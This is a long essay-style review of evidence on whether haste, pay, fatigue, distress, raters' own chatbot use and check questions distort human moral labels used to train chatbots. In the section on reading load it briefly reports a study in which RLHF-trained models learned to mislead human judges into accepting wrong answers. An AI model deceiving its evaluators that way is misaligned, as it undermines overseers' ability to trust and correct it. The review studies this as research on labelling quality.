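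Tinghög's own study was much larger, with more than 1,400 participants in Sweden, Austria and the United States. The part on time limits had 1,102 participants. About half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, with a timer on the screen. The others had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering but had no time limit. The table gives the share who said that the sacrifice was morally right.

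| Dilemma | Answered within 35 seconds | Waited at least 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Divert a trolley from five people towards one | 66% | 59% |
| Push a stranger off a footbridge to save five | 25% | 15% |
| Divert deadly fumes from three patients towards one | 59% | 55% |
| Throw an injured person out of a sinking lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The two averages do not differ significantly, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. But answers to some of the individual dilemmas do differ. Hurried people were ten points more likely to approve of pushing the stranger, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts, and seven points more likely to approve of diverting the trolley. They were about five points less likely to approve in the lifeboat case, although this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and country.

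A company that looked only at the average would miss these differences, which could matter for training. A rise in approval from 15 to 25 per cent nearly doubles the odds. Suppose haste makes raters more likely to favour the comforting lie in deathbed requests and less likely to favour it in requests for job references. The average might then look unaffected, but haste would still change how the chatbot learned to answer both kinds of request.

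In English, the four texts are about 110 to 135 words long and take roughly 26 to 32 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. If the 35-second limit started when the text appeared, a typical reader had less than ten seconds left to think, and slower readers may have judged a story they hadn't finished. Some of them may have guessed. Guessing would help explain the footbridge result, because it would raise a 15 per cent share towards 50. But it can't explain the switch result, where the share rose from 59 per cent to 66, because guessing would have lowered it towards 50.

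### Two reviews of the evidence

The largest meta-analysis on this question, *Intuitive deontology?* (2025) by Alina Fahrenwaldt and colleagues, pools 731 effects from 139 studies. It found a small but statistically significant average effect in the direction Greene's theory predicts, with an odds ratio of 1.18.

An odds ratio of 1.18 means that the odds of a rule-based verdict were 18 per cent higher when people judged intuitively. Suppose half of the people who reflect on a dilemma give the rule-based verdict, so that the odds are 1 to 1. Among people who judge intuitively, the odds are then 1.18 to 1, and

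1.18 / (1 + 1.18) ≈ 0.54

or 54 per cent. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.10 to 1.26, which corresponds to between 52 and 56 per cent.

If haste had the same effect on a comparison that 100 unhurried raters would split evenly, the split would become 54 to 46. This change is small, but training with a weak penalty can magnify even a three-point shift.

A narrower meta-analysis from 2024 found no significant effect, but its estimate was not very different from this one's. It pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants in total and put the effect at 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. The larger review's odds ratio of 1.18 is about 0.09 standard deviations by the usual conversion. Starting from an even split, the narrower review's estimate gives about 53 per cent, compared with 54 for the larger one.

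The two reviews therefore differ mainly on whether the effect is distinguishable from zero. The larger one included about twice as many studies, which makes a small effect easier to detect. The narrower one included only judgments about what someone should do or whether an act was acceptable, and excluded studies that asked people what they would do themselves. It was also limited to four kinds of manipulation: time limits, mental load, exhaustion or stress, and instructions or exercises meant to prompt either reflection or intuition.

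Even the small effect may be an overestimate. In the narrower review, hardly any small published studies went against Greene's theory, which suggests that researchers left some unfavourable results unpublished. A standard correction for this lowered the estimate to about zero. The larger review also searched for unpublished work, but the effect it found is so small that even a modest number of missing studies could account for much of it.

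The narrower review also found a significant effect in studies of students but not in studies of online workers, who are more like raters. Results varied a good deal around the average in both the review and Tinghög's experiment. The 68 studies differed by far more than chance would explain.

On the whole, this evidence favours the defenders of quick labels. Hurrying people through a short dilemma changes the average verdict by a few percentage points at most. Haste may still change verdicts on particular cases by much more, in directions nobody can yet predict.

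### Making people reflect

Time limits might seem harmless only because people who have plenty of time don't use it, so some experimenters have tried to make participants think harder.

In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported that people gave more outcome-based verdicts if they had first taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short mathematical puzzles with counterintuitive answers. The puzzles were meant to put people in a reflective frame of mind. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the result, reported in 2018 and 2023.

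Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tried four methods on more than 1,800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They made some wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, promised others double pay for the "right" answer, told others they would have to explain their answers in detail, and gave others a math puzzle first. The cases came from the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of language, not from ethics. In one, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that broke days ago but happens to be right, and participants said whether she knows what time it is.

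Kneer and colleagues compared these groups with ordinary participants 18 times and found signs of a difference only twice. Both times, the extra reflection moved people away from the answer that most philosophers accept, though only the difference for extra pay was statistically significant on its own. Participants who chose to take longer answered much like the quick ones. The experiments could have missed small effects, and people may reflect differently about a dying father than about a stopped clock. But the participants were crowdworkers paid 20 to 50 cents for a short task, so in that respect they were more like raters than students or professors are.

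Another possibility is that these methods don't make people reflect. A person made to wait 40 seconds before answering, for example, can spend that time without thinking about the question. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, note growing doubts about whether such techniques work, though researchers use them regularly.

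This objection is harder to raise against *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), because most of the participants had doctorates and half were asked to reflect before answering. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites this study of philosophers against the authority of considered judgments. The study compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The half asked to reflect were told to weigh arguments on both sides and to imagine the case described differently, and they had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for everyone else.

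Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would protect people from an order effect, in which the verdict on one case depends on which case came before it. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants gave diverting the trolley an average of 3.2 if they saw that case first. The average was 4.2 if they had just judged a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the trolley's path. Philosophers showed the effect about as strongly as the other academics, including those who specialized in ethics and those who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases. The instructions to reflect and the delay did not reduce the order effect.

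Reflection did change some verdicts, though. Thirty-nine per cent of the reflective group gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the people who thought for longer were just as sensitive to the order in which they saw the cases. So if labels change when a company gives raters more time, they haven't necessarily improved.

Order effects probably influence raters too, since they judge one item after another. A rater who has just rejected a forged job reference may be harsher on the message to the father than one who has just approved a comforting story for a frightened child. More time per item might not reduce this effect. Giving each rater the items in a different random order would keep it from pushing all the labels in the same direction, though it would still affect individual labels.

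### What people think about

Some later experiments suggest that what people think about matters more than how long they think. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023), Ng, Luke and Gawronski had some people think about the reasons for their verdicts and others rely on their intuitions. In an ordinary trolley dilemma, a person who refuses to push one stranger to save five may be following a rule against killing, giving little weight to the five deaths, or just preferring not to act. To separate these explanations, the researchers varied the dilemmas so that a moral norm sometimes forbade the action (as "do not lie" does) and sometimes required it (as "help those in need" does), and the benefits sometimes outweighed the costs and sometimes didn't.

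*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. In all three, people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral norms, whereas Greene's theory would predict more attention to outcomes. Sensitivity to consequences rose in only one experiment. The extra time people took did not consistently explain the effect. In the third experiment, a group that thought about their intuitions instead of their reasons did not become more sensitive to norms.

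If this carries over to labelling, a company could keep the same timer and still change its labels by asking raters to think of a reason before they choose. In the father's case, more of them might notice that the message attributes to the brother things he didn't say, and choose B. Haidt would probably reply that people asked for reasons tend to pick whatever is easiest to defend, and "it's a lie" is easy to defend. The experiments show that verdicts changed, but not that they became more accurate.

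Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, found something similar in a game played for money. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate or exploit the other, and participants could then give up some of their own money to punish their partner. Under time pressure, players who had cooperated were less likely to punish a partner for exploiting them. Hurried players also punished with less regard for what their partner had done. In a second experiment, a pause for thought made players who had cooperated more likely to punish exploitation.

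In a third experiment, participants told to consider their own interests punished exploitation less than those told to consider fairness. A rater given four more minutes for the father's case can likewise spend them thinking about the father and his sons or guessing which answer the reviewers expect. However, choosing a punishment in a game differs from judging someone else's dilemma, and participants learned only at the end that their partners were computer programs.

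### Talking it over

Some evidence supports Haidt's view that discussion changes moral judgments. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 Japanese students to judge the switch case three times. The experimenter first read the case aloud and gave them five seconds to answer. They then answered again without a time limit, and a third time after discussing it for about five minutes in groups of three or four. The share in favour of pulling the lever fell from 52.9 per cent to 43.7 and then to 37.0.

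The students heard the whole case before the five seconds began, so the limit mostly restricted their thinking rather than their reading, unlike the limit in Tinghög's experiment. In both studies, hurried people were more willing to divert the trolley. But all the students went through the three stages in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times without the extra time or the discussion. Some of the change may have come from answering again, or from the questionnaire about rights and responsibility that the students filled in after their first verdict.

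After the discussion, the students also agreed more strongly with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person". Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the students became less willing to act because they were concerned about what others would think. This complicates the idea that discussion improves moral judgment. Raters who discuss the father's message might reject it because they have thought about the brother, or because none of them wants to be seen defending a lie. Either reason would produce the same label, as would the pressure from a domineering colleague that GlobalLogic's workers described.

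Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, propose a slower way to collect moral judgments without a group discussion. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI model should respond to a difficult request and helps them state the value behind their view. Participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in that situation. The researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to those that people consider wiser.

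In the father's case, one participant might begin with "comfort the dying". When asked what comfort requires, they might arrive at a more specific value, such as "help families say true things while they still can". Other participants would then consider whether someone who moved from the first value to the second had become wiser. The result records what people cared about and which considerations they thought should take priority, which a vote for A or B would not show.

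The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction with the process, not how many people would have answered differently in a hurry, so they can't show whether the interviews changed anyone's verdict or only made people more willing to accept the outcome.

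A company could test whether an interview or discussion changes raters' verdicts or only their confidence by recording each rater's choice and confidence beforehand, and again afterwards in private. If 70 of 100 raters chose A both times but felt surer the second time, the discussion would have added confidence without changing the labels. If the majority grew from 70 to 90, verdicts would have changed, but the company would still need the raters' reasons to tell persuasion from conformity.

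### How much raters have to read

Most of this research used cases that people can read in half a minute. A trolley dilemma gives every relevant fact in about 120 words, and the participant only has to weigh them. Two 500-word chatbot answers contain about eight times as much text and take about four minutes to read. A rater also has to read the user's request and work out which differences between the answers matter.

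The experiments on moral dilemmas found that haste makes little difference on average, but they mostly concern time to think. They are therefore weak evidence about raters who run out of time before they finish reading.

People miss a lot even when a text is short and they have no time limit. Kneer and colleagues discarded the answers of 626 people, about a quarter of the participants in their five experiments, mostly for failing an attention test or getting a question about the case wrong. A labelling project without such checks would keep comparable answers and train on them.

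People can make many mistakes when they judge longer material under a time limit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the model was trained with RLHF, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming tasks. The study tested judgments of correctness rather than moral judgments. It also did not compare short limits with long ones, so it can't show how many of the mistakes were due to lack of time.

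Missing part of an answer could change moral labels by much more than the meta-analyses would suggest. Suppose answer A is a long, affectionate letter in which the false message of forgiveness comes near the end. Of the raters who read that far, 60 per cent choose B. Of those who don't, only 30 per cent choose B, because all they have seen of A is its warmth. If the time limit stops half of the raters from reaching the message, the share choosing B is

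0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

The majority now favors A instead of B, and the 15-point change is almost four times as large as the one *Intuitive deontology?* implies. The percentages are invented, but an effect of this size requires no unusual assumptions.

The size of the effect depends on where the morally important part of an answer appears. Raters can probably judge refusals quickly, because they are usually obvious from the first line. A false promise in the eighth paragraph, or advice that is harmful only in combination with something the user mentioned earlier, is much easier to miss. Haste may therefore do the least harm to labels about whether a chatbot should refuse, and the most to labels about long answers that are mostly good but contain one serious fault.

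Experienced raters may also learn to skim for such faults. Someone who has judged thousands of answers might find the false message in twenty seconds, so estimates based on reading speed may exaggerate the problem. The studies of dilemmas don't test this, because their participants judged only a handful of cases.

### The missing experiment

The most direct way to test whether task timers change moral labels would be to have raters make the same moral comparisons between chatbot answers under randomly assigned short or long time limits. No published experiment seems to have done this.

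Such an experiment would need both short and long answers. If a two-minute limit changed verdicts only on the long ones, raters probably missed content, and a company could allow more time for longer texts. If it changed verdicts on short answers too, raters would seem to need more time to think. Asking raters about the content of each answer, but only after they had chosen, would help separate the two explanations. The experimenters would also have to pay both groups the same hourly rate and make sure nobody lost work for being slow. Otherwise, they would also be testing the effects of pay and job security.

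The number of raters needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 60 to 45 per cent on a single comparison, the experimenters would need about 170 raters in each group. If one group had a two-minute limit and the other a ten-minute limit, and everyone earned $15 an hour and used all the time allowed, wages would total about $510. Detecting a shift from 50 to 54 per cent would take about 2,400 raters in each group and cost about $7,300. Combining many comparisons would provide more data, but averaging them could hide opposite effects like those Tinghög and colleagues found in individual dilemmas.

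A difference between the groups would not show which verdicts were better. The experimenters could get some evidence by showing the hurried raters their choices again, with both answers and no time limit, and asking whether they stood by them. A rater who had chosen A without reading as far as the false message might say they would never have approved it. Others might read the whole letter, think about the brother, and choose A again.

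## Whether pay, fatigue and distress change the labels

Besides time limits, low pay may make raters careless, long sessions may tire them, and violent or abusive material may upset them. Any of these could add random errors to the labels or, much worse, push many labels towards the same answer.

Suppose careful raters would split 70–30 in favour of answer A, the false message to the dying father, but 30 per cent of the labels come from raters who aren't trying. If those raters choose at random, A's share falls to 64 per cent (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50). A still has the majority, and more labels would make that clearer. If they always choose B instead, perhaps because it is shorter, A's share falls to 49 per cent. B then has the majority, and more labels would make the company more confident in a result that careful raters would reject.

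In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that a rater either compares two answers carefully or picks one at random. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but a bored rater may well pick the answer that looks nicer.

### The amount of pay

In the best-known experiment on pay for online piecework, Mason and Watts (2009) paid people to put jumbled traffic-camera images, shot two seconds apart, back in order. This is quite difficult when traffic is moving slowly, according to a Penn Gazette report on a lecture by Watts. Mason and Watts assigned people to one of three pay levels without telling them that the others existed. Better-paid workers did more of the work but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts thought this was because better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no better rewarded than anyone else.

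Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They asked 1,000 workers to find 20 spelling errors inserted into an article of 500 to 700 words. All the workers accepted the job for $0.50. Some then learned that they would get an extra dollar regardless of how they performed. They found 1.3 more errors on average than workers who got no extra pay.

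Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to what workers believe they must do to get paid at all. A client on Mechanical Turk can reject a worker's submission, which costs the worker the fee and lowers their approval rating. Workers proofreading an article don't know how many errors are enough, so a higher fee gives them more reason to find extra errors to avoid rejection. To test this, the researchers promised some workers their basic pay if they found just one error. Among workers with no bonus, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it.

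Some of the workers' diligence therefore seems to have come from fear of rejection. This does no harm in proofreading, where workers please the client by finding errors. A rater who fears rejection over the father's message can also work harder, but may spend the extra effort guessing what the client thinks of white lies. If most raters guess alike, their labels will lean towards the view they think the client holds.

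Neither experiment involved a moral judgment. Ordering images is a perceptual task with a correct answer, and spotting a misspelled word is more or less the same kind of task. The experiments show that higher pay sometimes improves accuracy and sometimes only increases the amount of work people do.

### The form of pay

Ho and colleagues also tested bonuses that depended on quality. In the proofreading task, some workers could earn the extra dollar only by finding 75 per cent of the errors that other workers found. They did about as well as those who got the dollar unconditionally, but cost an average of $0.97 each instead of $1.50. The researchers then tried quality bonuses on three other tasks.

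| Task | Workers | Did a quality bonus help? | Did slower workers do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find spelling errors | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Say whether two pictures are identical | 800 invited | Yes | Yes |
| Transcribe handwriting | 220 | Barely | No |
| Transcribe heavily accented speech | 400 | No | No |

Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help with effort-responsive tasks, where extra effort produces better work. Bonuses didn't improve transcription of either handwriting or speech. Workers transcribing handwriting already got 95 per cent of the words right, so they had little room to improve. Those transcribing speech got only 75 per cent right, but trying harder didn't help them make out the accents.

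The size and terms of the bonus mattered too. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect on proofreading. Workers who could earn the bonus only by finding every error that others had found did no better than workers who were offered none, perhaps because some gave up.

Extra effort may help raters with one part of the father's case but not another. If the false message is in the eighth paragraph of a long letter, finding it is much like proofreading, and a bonus might well get more raters to read that far. Effort may help less in deciding whether mercy justifies the lie, since a willing rater may think about it for a long time without noticing anything new. When Kneer and colleagues promised double pay for the "right" answer to philosophical puzzles, the offer mostly made no clear difference to participants' answers.

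Ho and colleagues recommend piloting any new task by paying a few workers a fixed fee and plotting the quality of their work against the time they took. When the task was finding spelling errors, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found. For the father's case, a company could easily measure the time, but it couldn't plot quality until it had decided which answer was right.

A company can avoid that decision by rewarding agreement among raters instead. Ho and colleagues did so in the proofreading task, where the errors other workers found were a fair guide to the errors in the text. They also describe an earlier comparison of fourteen incentive schemes by Shaw and colleagues. Of the four schemes that tied pay to performance, only the one that penalized workers for disagreeing with others significantly changed the quality of the work. Under such a scheme, the 30 raters who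 favour B for the father's message would earn more by choosing A.

Even if piece rates changed nobody's judgment, the dataset would mostly record the judgments of people who decide quickly. If one rater takes two minutes per comparison and another takes six, and they work the same hours, the faster one supplies three-quarters of the labels. *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* describes a large online experiment in which performance pay strongly increased output. Mason and Watts found in a second experiment that paying by quota, rather than by the piece, got better work for less money.

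### Flat rates and time caps

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of how researchers measure agreement among annotators, also warns that flat fees per item reward speed over accuracy. James relies for this point on Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022), who note that a flat fee can still seem fair to someone who thinks people should be paid for results. Flat fees can also result in pay far from what clients intended. In one case that Salminen and colleagues examined, clients estimated the working time from a pilot and paid 168 per cent more than they would have using the actual average time. In another, they paid 16 per cent less than the minimum wage they had intended.

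One proposed remedy is a time cap, on the theory that if everyone spends the same time, a flat fee gives everyone the same hourly wage. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 30 workers on Prolific, who identified the breed of dog in 250 photographs. Each photograph disappeared after a tenth of a second, one second or two and a half seconds, depending on the worker's group. Workers could then take as long as they liked to answer.

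Average accuracy was 88 per cent with the shortest time limit, 98 per cent with one second and 96 per cent with two and a half seconds. When the researchers sampled three workers from the group with the shortest limit and kept only the photographs on which enough of them agreed, 99.6 per cent of the agreed labels were correct, but this left only 161 of the 250 photographs.

Lim and colleagues suggest giving the remaining photos to more workers or allowing more time for them, which is sensible for photos of dogs. If a company filtered moral comparisons the same way, it would keep the ones nearly everybody finds easy and set aside cases like the father's. More time might not bring agreement on those cases, because people can disagree about a comforting lie even when they have all the relevant information.

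James cites this experiment as evidence that strict viewing limits make workers less satisfied. Lim and colleagues concluded instead that workers prefer shorter limits, but their evidence is weak. It comes from a questionnaire about how people generally feel, and six of the ten workers in the fastest group complained that the photographs went by too quickly.

### Fatigue, practice and boredom

James also writes that long sessions without breaks tire annotators and make their answers more variable. James cites two studies for this. One is about crowdworkers' physical health, and the other, by Lim and colleagues, reported no major fatigue effect. They tracked the accuracy of five workers from each group across the 250 photographs. It mostly held steady, although two workers in the fastest group became less accurate at about the same point. The job took less than 45 minutes, so the study can't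 show how raters perform several hours into a shift.

The group with two and a half seconds per photograph did slightly worse than the group with one second, and the researchers wonder whether boredom was the reason. Four of its ten members complained that the pace was too slow, because they couldn't answer until the photograph disappeared. With only ten people in each group, the difference may be due to chance. But if boredom was the reason, a longer compulsory wait may not always give better labels.

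Tiredness, boredom and practice all build up over a session, so any of them could explain a change in labels between the first hour and the fourth. Suppose 50 per cent of raters choose B in the first hour and 58 per cent in the fourth, with the comparisons in random order so that the later ones are no harder. An experimenter could give some raters, chosen at random, a half-hour rest before a fifth hour. If the share choosing B then returns to 50 per cent, those raters were probably tired. If it stays at 58, practice is more likely, since people don't forget what they have learned in half an hour. Switching other raters to a different kind of comparison instead of letting them rest would help to identify boredom.

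Some studies of fatigue assume its effect instead of measuring it. For a master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) built a system that assigns each item to the most suitable annotator based on mood, tiredness and past accuracy, and found that it reduced errors. However, the annotators were simulated, and Mortágua set in advance how much fatigue would lower their performance, at 2 per cent in some runs and 4 per cent in others. The thesis shows how a company might use information about tiredness if it had any, but not how much tiredness affects annotators' work.

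The clearest evidence on order concerns moral labels, though it isn't about fatigue. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) summarizes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. People marked 46.6 per cent of the tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, 39.3 per cent when the offensive language question came first, and 41.3 per cent when both questions were on one screen.

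That seven-point difference is larger than the average effect of haste in the studies of moral dilemmas, and it did not depend on raters being rushed, tired or underpaid. Perhaps people who have already called a tweet offensive feel they have registered their objection. Whatever the cause, a form with a fixed order biases all raters in the same direction, so hiring more of them would not help. A company could at least balance the effect by giving each version to half the raters.

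Beck and colleagues reported in 2024 that the order in which people see the tweets also changes their judgments. This could matter late in a shift if tired raters rely more on comparison with the last few items and less on a fresh reading. But order could also affect judgments in the first ten minutes, as it did among the philosophers who judged trolley cases more harshly after reading about a person being pushed.

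Fatigue may also have the same effect as haste. If tired raters stop reading after three paragraphs, they will favour the answer with the better opening, so fatigue will bias the labels as well as add random error.

### Distress

Raters who compare answers for safety have to read harmful requests. One widely used dataset of safety comparisons includes requests for help with bullying a classmate, humiliating a former partner and smuggling weapons across a border. Content moderators see much worse. All four of the Sama workers whom Perrigo interviewed about labelling for OpenAI said the work had left them mentally scarred. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle American moderators' claims of psychological harm.

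These are strong reasons to limit exposure and to pay for proper care, but they don't establish whether distress changes the labels. Perrigo's workers described what the material did to them, but nobody in that investigation compared their labels before and after a bad week. The worry is that distress from one item carries over to the next. Some of Wang and colleagues' raters wrote of their disgust at AI-generated images, but they were responding to the image they were rating, and their disgust may have been a good reason for the rating.

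Distress from violent material could affect later judgments in either direction. After a morning of reading descriptions of torture, one rater may find a lie to a dying man too trivial to object to and choose A, while another may have become more alert to all cruelty and choose B. If the two reactions were equally common, they would partly cancel out in the average, but raters who share a queue of violent material may well react alike. Distress could also change the labels if the people most troubled by the material leave, because those who remain may judge harm more leniently, even if no individual has changed their mind.

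An experimenter could separate these possibilities by giving raters the same ordinary comparisons after either a violent batch or a dull one. Exposing people to violent material only for research would be hard to justify, but a vendor that already distributes violent items at random could answer much of the question from its own records. It could check whether raters judge the next ordinary item differently after a violent one, and how long any difference lasts.

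### Raters who ask a chatbot

A bored, tired or badly paid rater can also hand the work to a chatbot, and the label then contains no human judgment of the case.

In an early study in 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of them had used a language model. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a program for detecting machine-written text. In a later experiment with a similar task, the estimate was about 30 per cent, and it fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made copying and pasting harder.

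These figures are old for such a fast-changing technology, and they concern writing tasks, where a chatbot saves a lot of typing. They are a poor guide to how many raters now paste two answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. This use would also be harder to detect, because a rater who follows the chatbot's advice submits only a click.

Chatbot use pushes labels in one direction if raters consult the same model or similar ones. Suppose 40 of 100 raters ask a chatbot about the father's message, and it always recommends B. The other 60 judge for themselves, and 42 of them choose A. B then wins by 58 labels to 42, although most of the raters who judged for themselves preferred A. A company that openly uses AI feedback at least chooses the model and the principles it applies. Here the company would be paying human rates for labels from an unknown model with unknown instructions.

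### What check questions can catch

Vendors can reply to much of this that they test raters before hiring them and plant check questions among the real items, so careless workers soon get caught. Some evidence supports this reply. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, hired 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic fee.

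For half the raters, the checks looked like ordinary comparisons, but were ones where a reward model's prediction was almost certain. Raters who passed them got 92.2 per cent of the other seven comparisons right, and raters who failed got 81.1 per cent right. For the other half, the checks contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the second answer. These checks separated good raters from bad ones less well. Raters who passed got 90.3 per cent right, and those who failed got 83.3 per cent right.

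The 11-point gap is less than one comparison in seven. Every rater was also offered the bonus, so the experiment shows that disguised checks help identify careful raters, not that they make anyone more careful. According to PBS's *Inside Amazon's Hidden Science Factory*, researchers also reuse obvious checks, such as asking whether you have ever had a fatal heart attack, and experienced workers who take surveys for a living recognize them immediately.

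All nine comparisons had fairly clear answers. The researchers had selected them that way, because when opinion on an item is evenly split, nobody can tell a thoughtful choice from a coin toss. The arithmetic is unforgiving even when the split is less even. Suppose a vendor uses five checks and requires raters to get all of them right:

| Share of careful raters who agree with each gold label | Careful raters who pass all five | Coin-tossers who pass all five |
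|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |

With clear items, the vendor keeps nearly all the careful raters and loses nearly all the careless ones. With items as contested as the father's case, it would dismiss 83 per cent of the careful raters and keep only those who happened to share the company's opinion five times in a row. These estimates assume that a rater's view on one item doesn't predict their view on another.

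Liu, Cai and colleagues say that a good check should have an answer that is certain and should resemble the ordinary items. It is hard to meet both requirements with moral comparisons. The right response to a request to bully a classmate is certain, but the request is little like the father's case, and a rater can get it right at a glance. Passing such checks is good evidence that raters are paying some attention, but weaker evidence that they read long letters to the end or thought about the brother.

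Such checks also fail to catch raters who ask a chatbot. In most of the six datasets the researchers examined, a reward model agreed with the human labels more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest. A vendor that picks its checks this way is picking questions that AI models answer well, so these raters should pass easily.

Adding more checks brings smaller gains than expected because raters adjust their effort in response. If a bonus depends on passing a fixed threshold, more checks make the test more precise, so a rater can do a little less work and still expect to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues calculate that the element of luck in who earns the bonus therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 to 400 checks reduces it by a little more than half. If raters didn't adjust their effort,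 it would shrink exponentially.

Mercor warns its customers that paying for quality requires an objective rating and will probably lead to disputes. A rater marked wrong about a comforting lie can't look up the answer, as they could for the date of a battle, and knows only that someone senior disagrees.

*How Humans Help LLMs* also starts from the problem that preference comparisons usually have no true label. It proposes judging raters by their consistency with themselves instead of by an expert's answers. A rater who chooses at random will contradict themselves half the time when they see the same comparison again. The method doesn't penalise the minority who favour B, provided they keep favouring it. But a rater who always picks the warmer answer without reading further is also perfectly consistent, and a rater who always asks the same chatbot is almost perfectly consistent.

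A vendor could also check whether raters had read the answers without grading their choices. After a rater had chosen between A and B, the form might ask whether either answer claimed that the brother had forgiven his father. That question has a correct answer regardless of what the rater thinks of the lie. It would catch raters who stopped at the third paragraph without penalizing those who read everything and still chose A.

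## Whether new labels correct old ones or only repeat them

A company that doubts its labels can pay for a new set. New labels will even out scattered mistakes about the message to the dying father, but they won't correct a mistake that most raters made because the timer was short. The objection that relabelling only collects more snap judgments therefore applies mainly to shared mistakes. This section starts with whether individual raters are consistent, because researchers know much more about that.

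### Answers without a settled opinion

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later research suggesting that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A paid rater has a stronger reason to answer, since a blank item may earn nothing.

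A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question brings to their attention. In well-known experiments, people chose one option directly but gave the other a higher number when they put a value on each. A rater might likewise choose answer A, the false message of forgiveness, on a day when they focus on the father's illness, and answer B, the truthful one, on a day when they notice that the brother never said any of it.

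That rater cares about both mercy and honesty, so either choice reflects something the rater values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a company can defensibly train on it. Asking again would help to estimate the 75 per cent, but it doesn't help with a non-attitude, because the rater has no opinion to estimate, only habits such as clicking on whichever answer is on the left.

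### Ratings that contradict each other

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two datasets. For PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries scored chatbots' answers. For PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, *PluriHarms*, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

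Two very similar items rated by the same person counted as an inconsistent pair if their scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within pairs. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

Some of the contradictions are large. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

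The overall percentages are less alarming than they first appear, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had both the same prompt and the same answer. In most of the others, the chatbot's answers differed, and one may have been better.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. It rests on only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers thought one request was worse. For example, they thought it worse to ask what personal details a school records about its pupils than to ask only how it records their grades. More than 100 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who gave the worse request the higher score, as the researchers thought they should. A stricter count that considers the direction of the difference finds 78 strong inconsistencies, or 11.6 per cent.

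Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of their own similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9 per cent. The median seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9 per cent were inconsistent. In that pool, the rate is almost the same for identical prompts as for loosely similar ones, which suggests that many of the scores differ because the answers being scored differ. The median therefore does not safely show that a typical rater contradicts themselves more than half the time.

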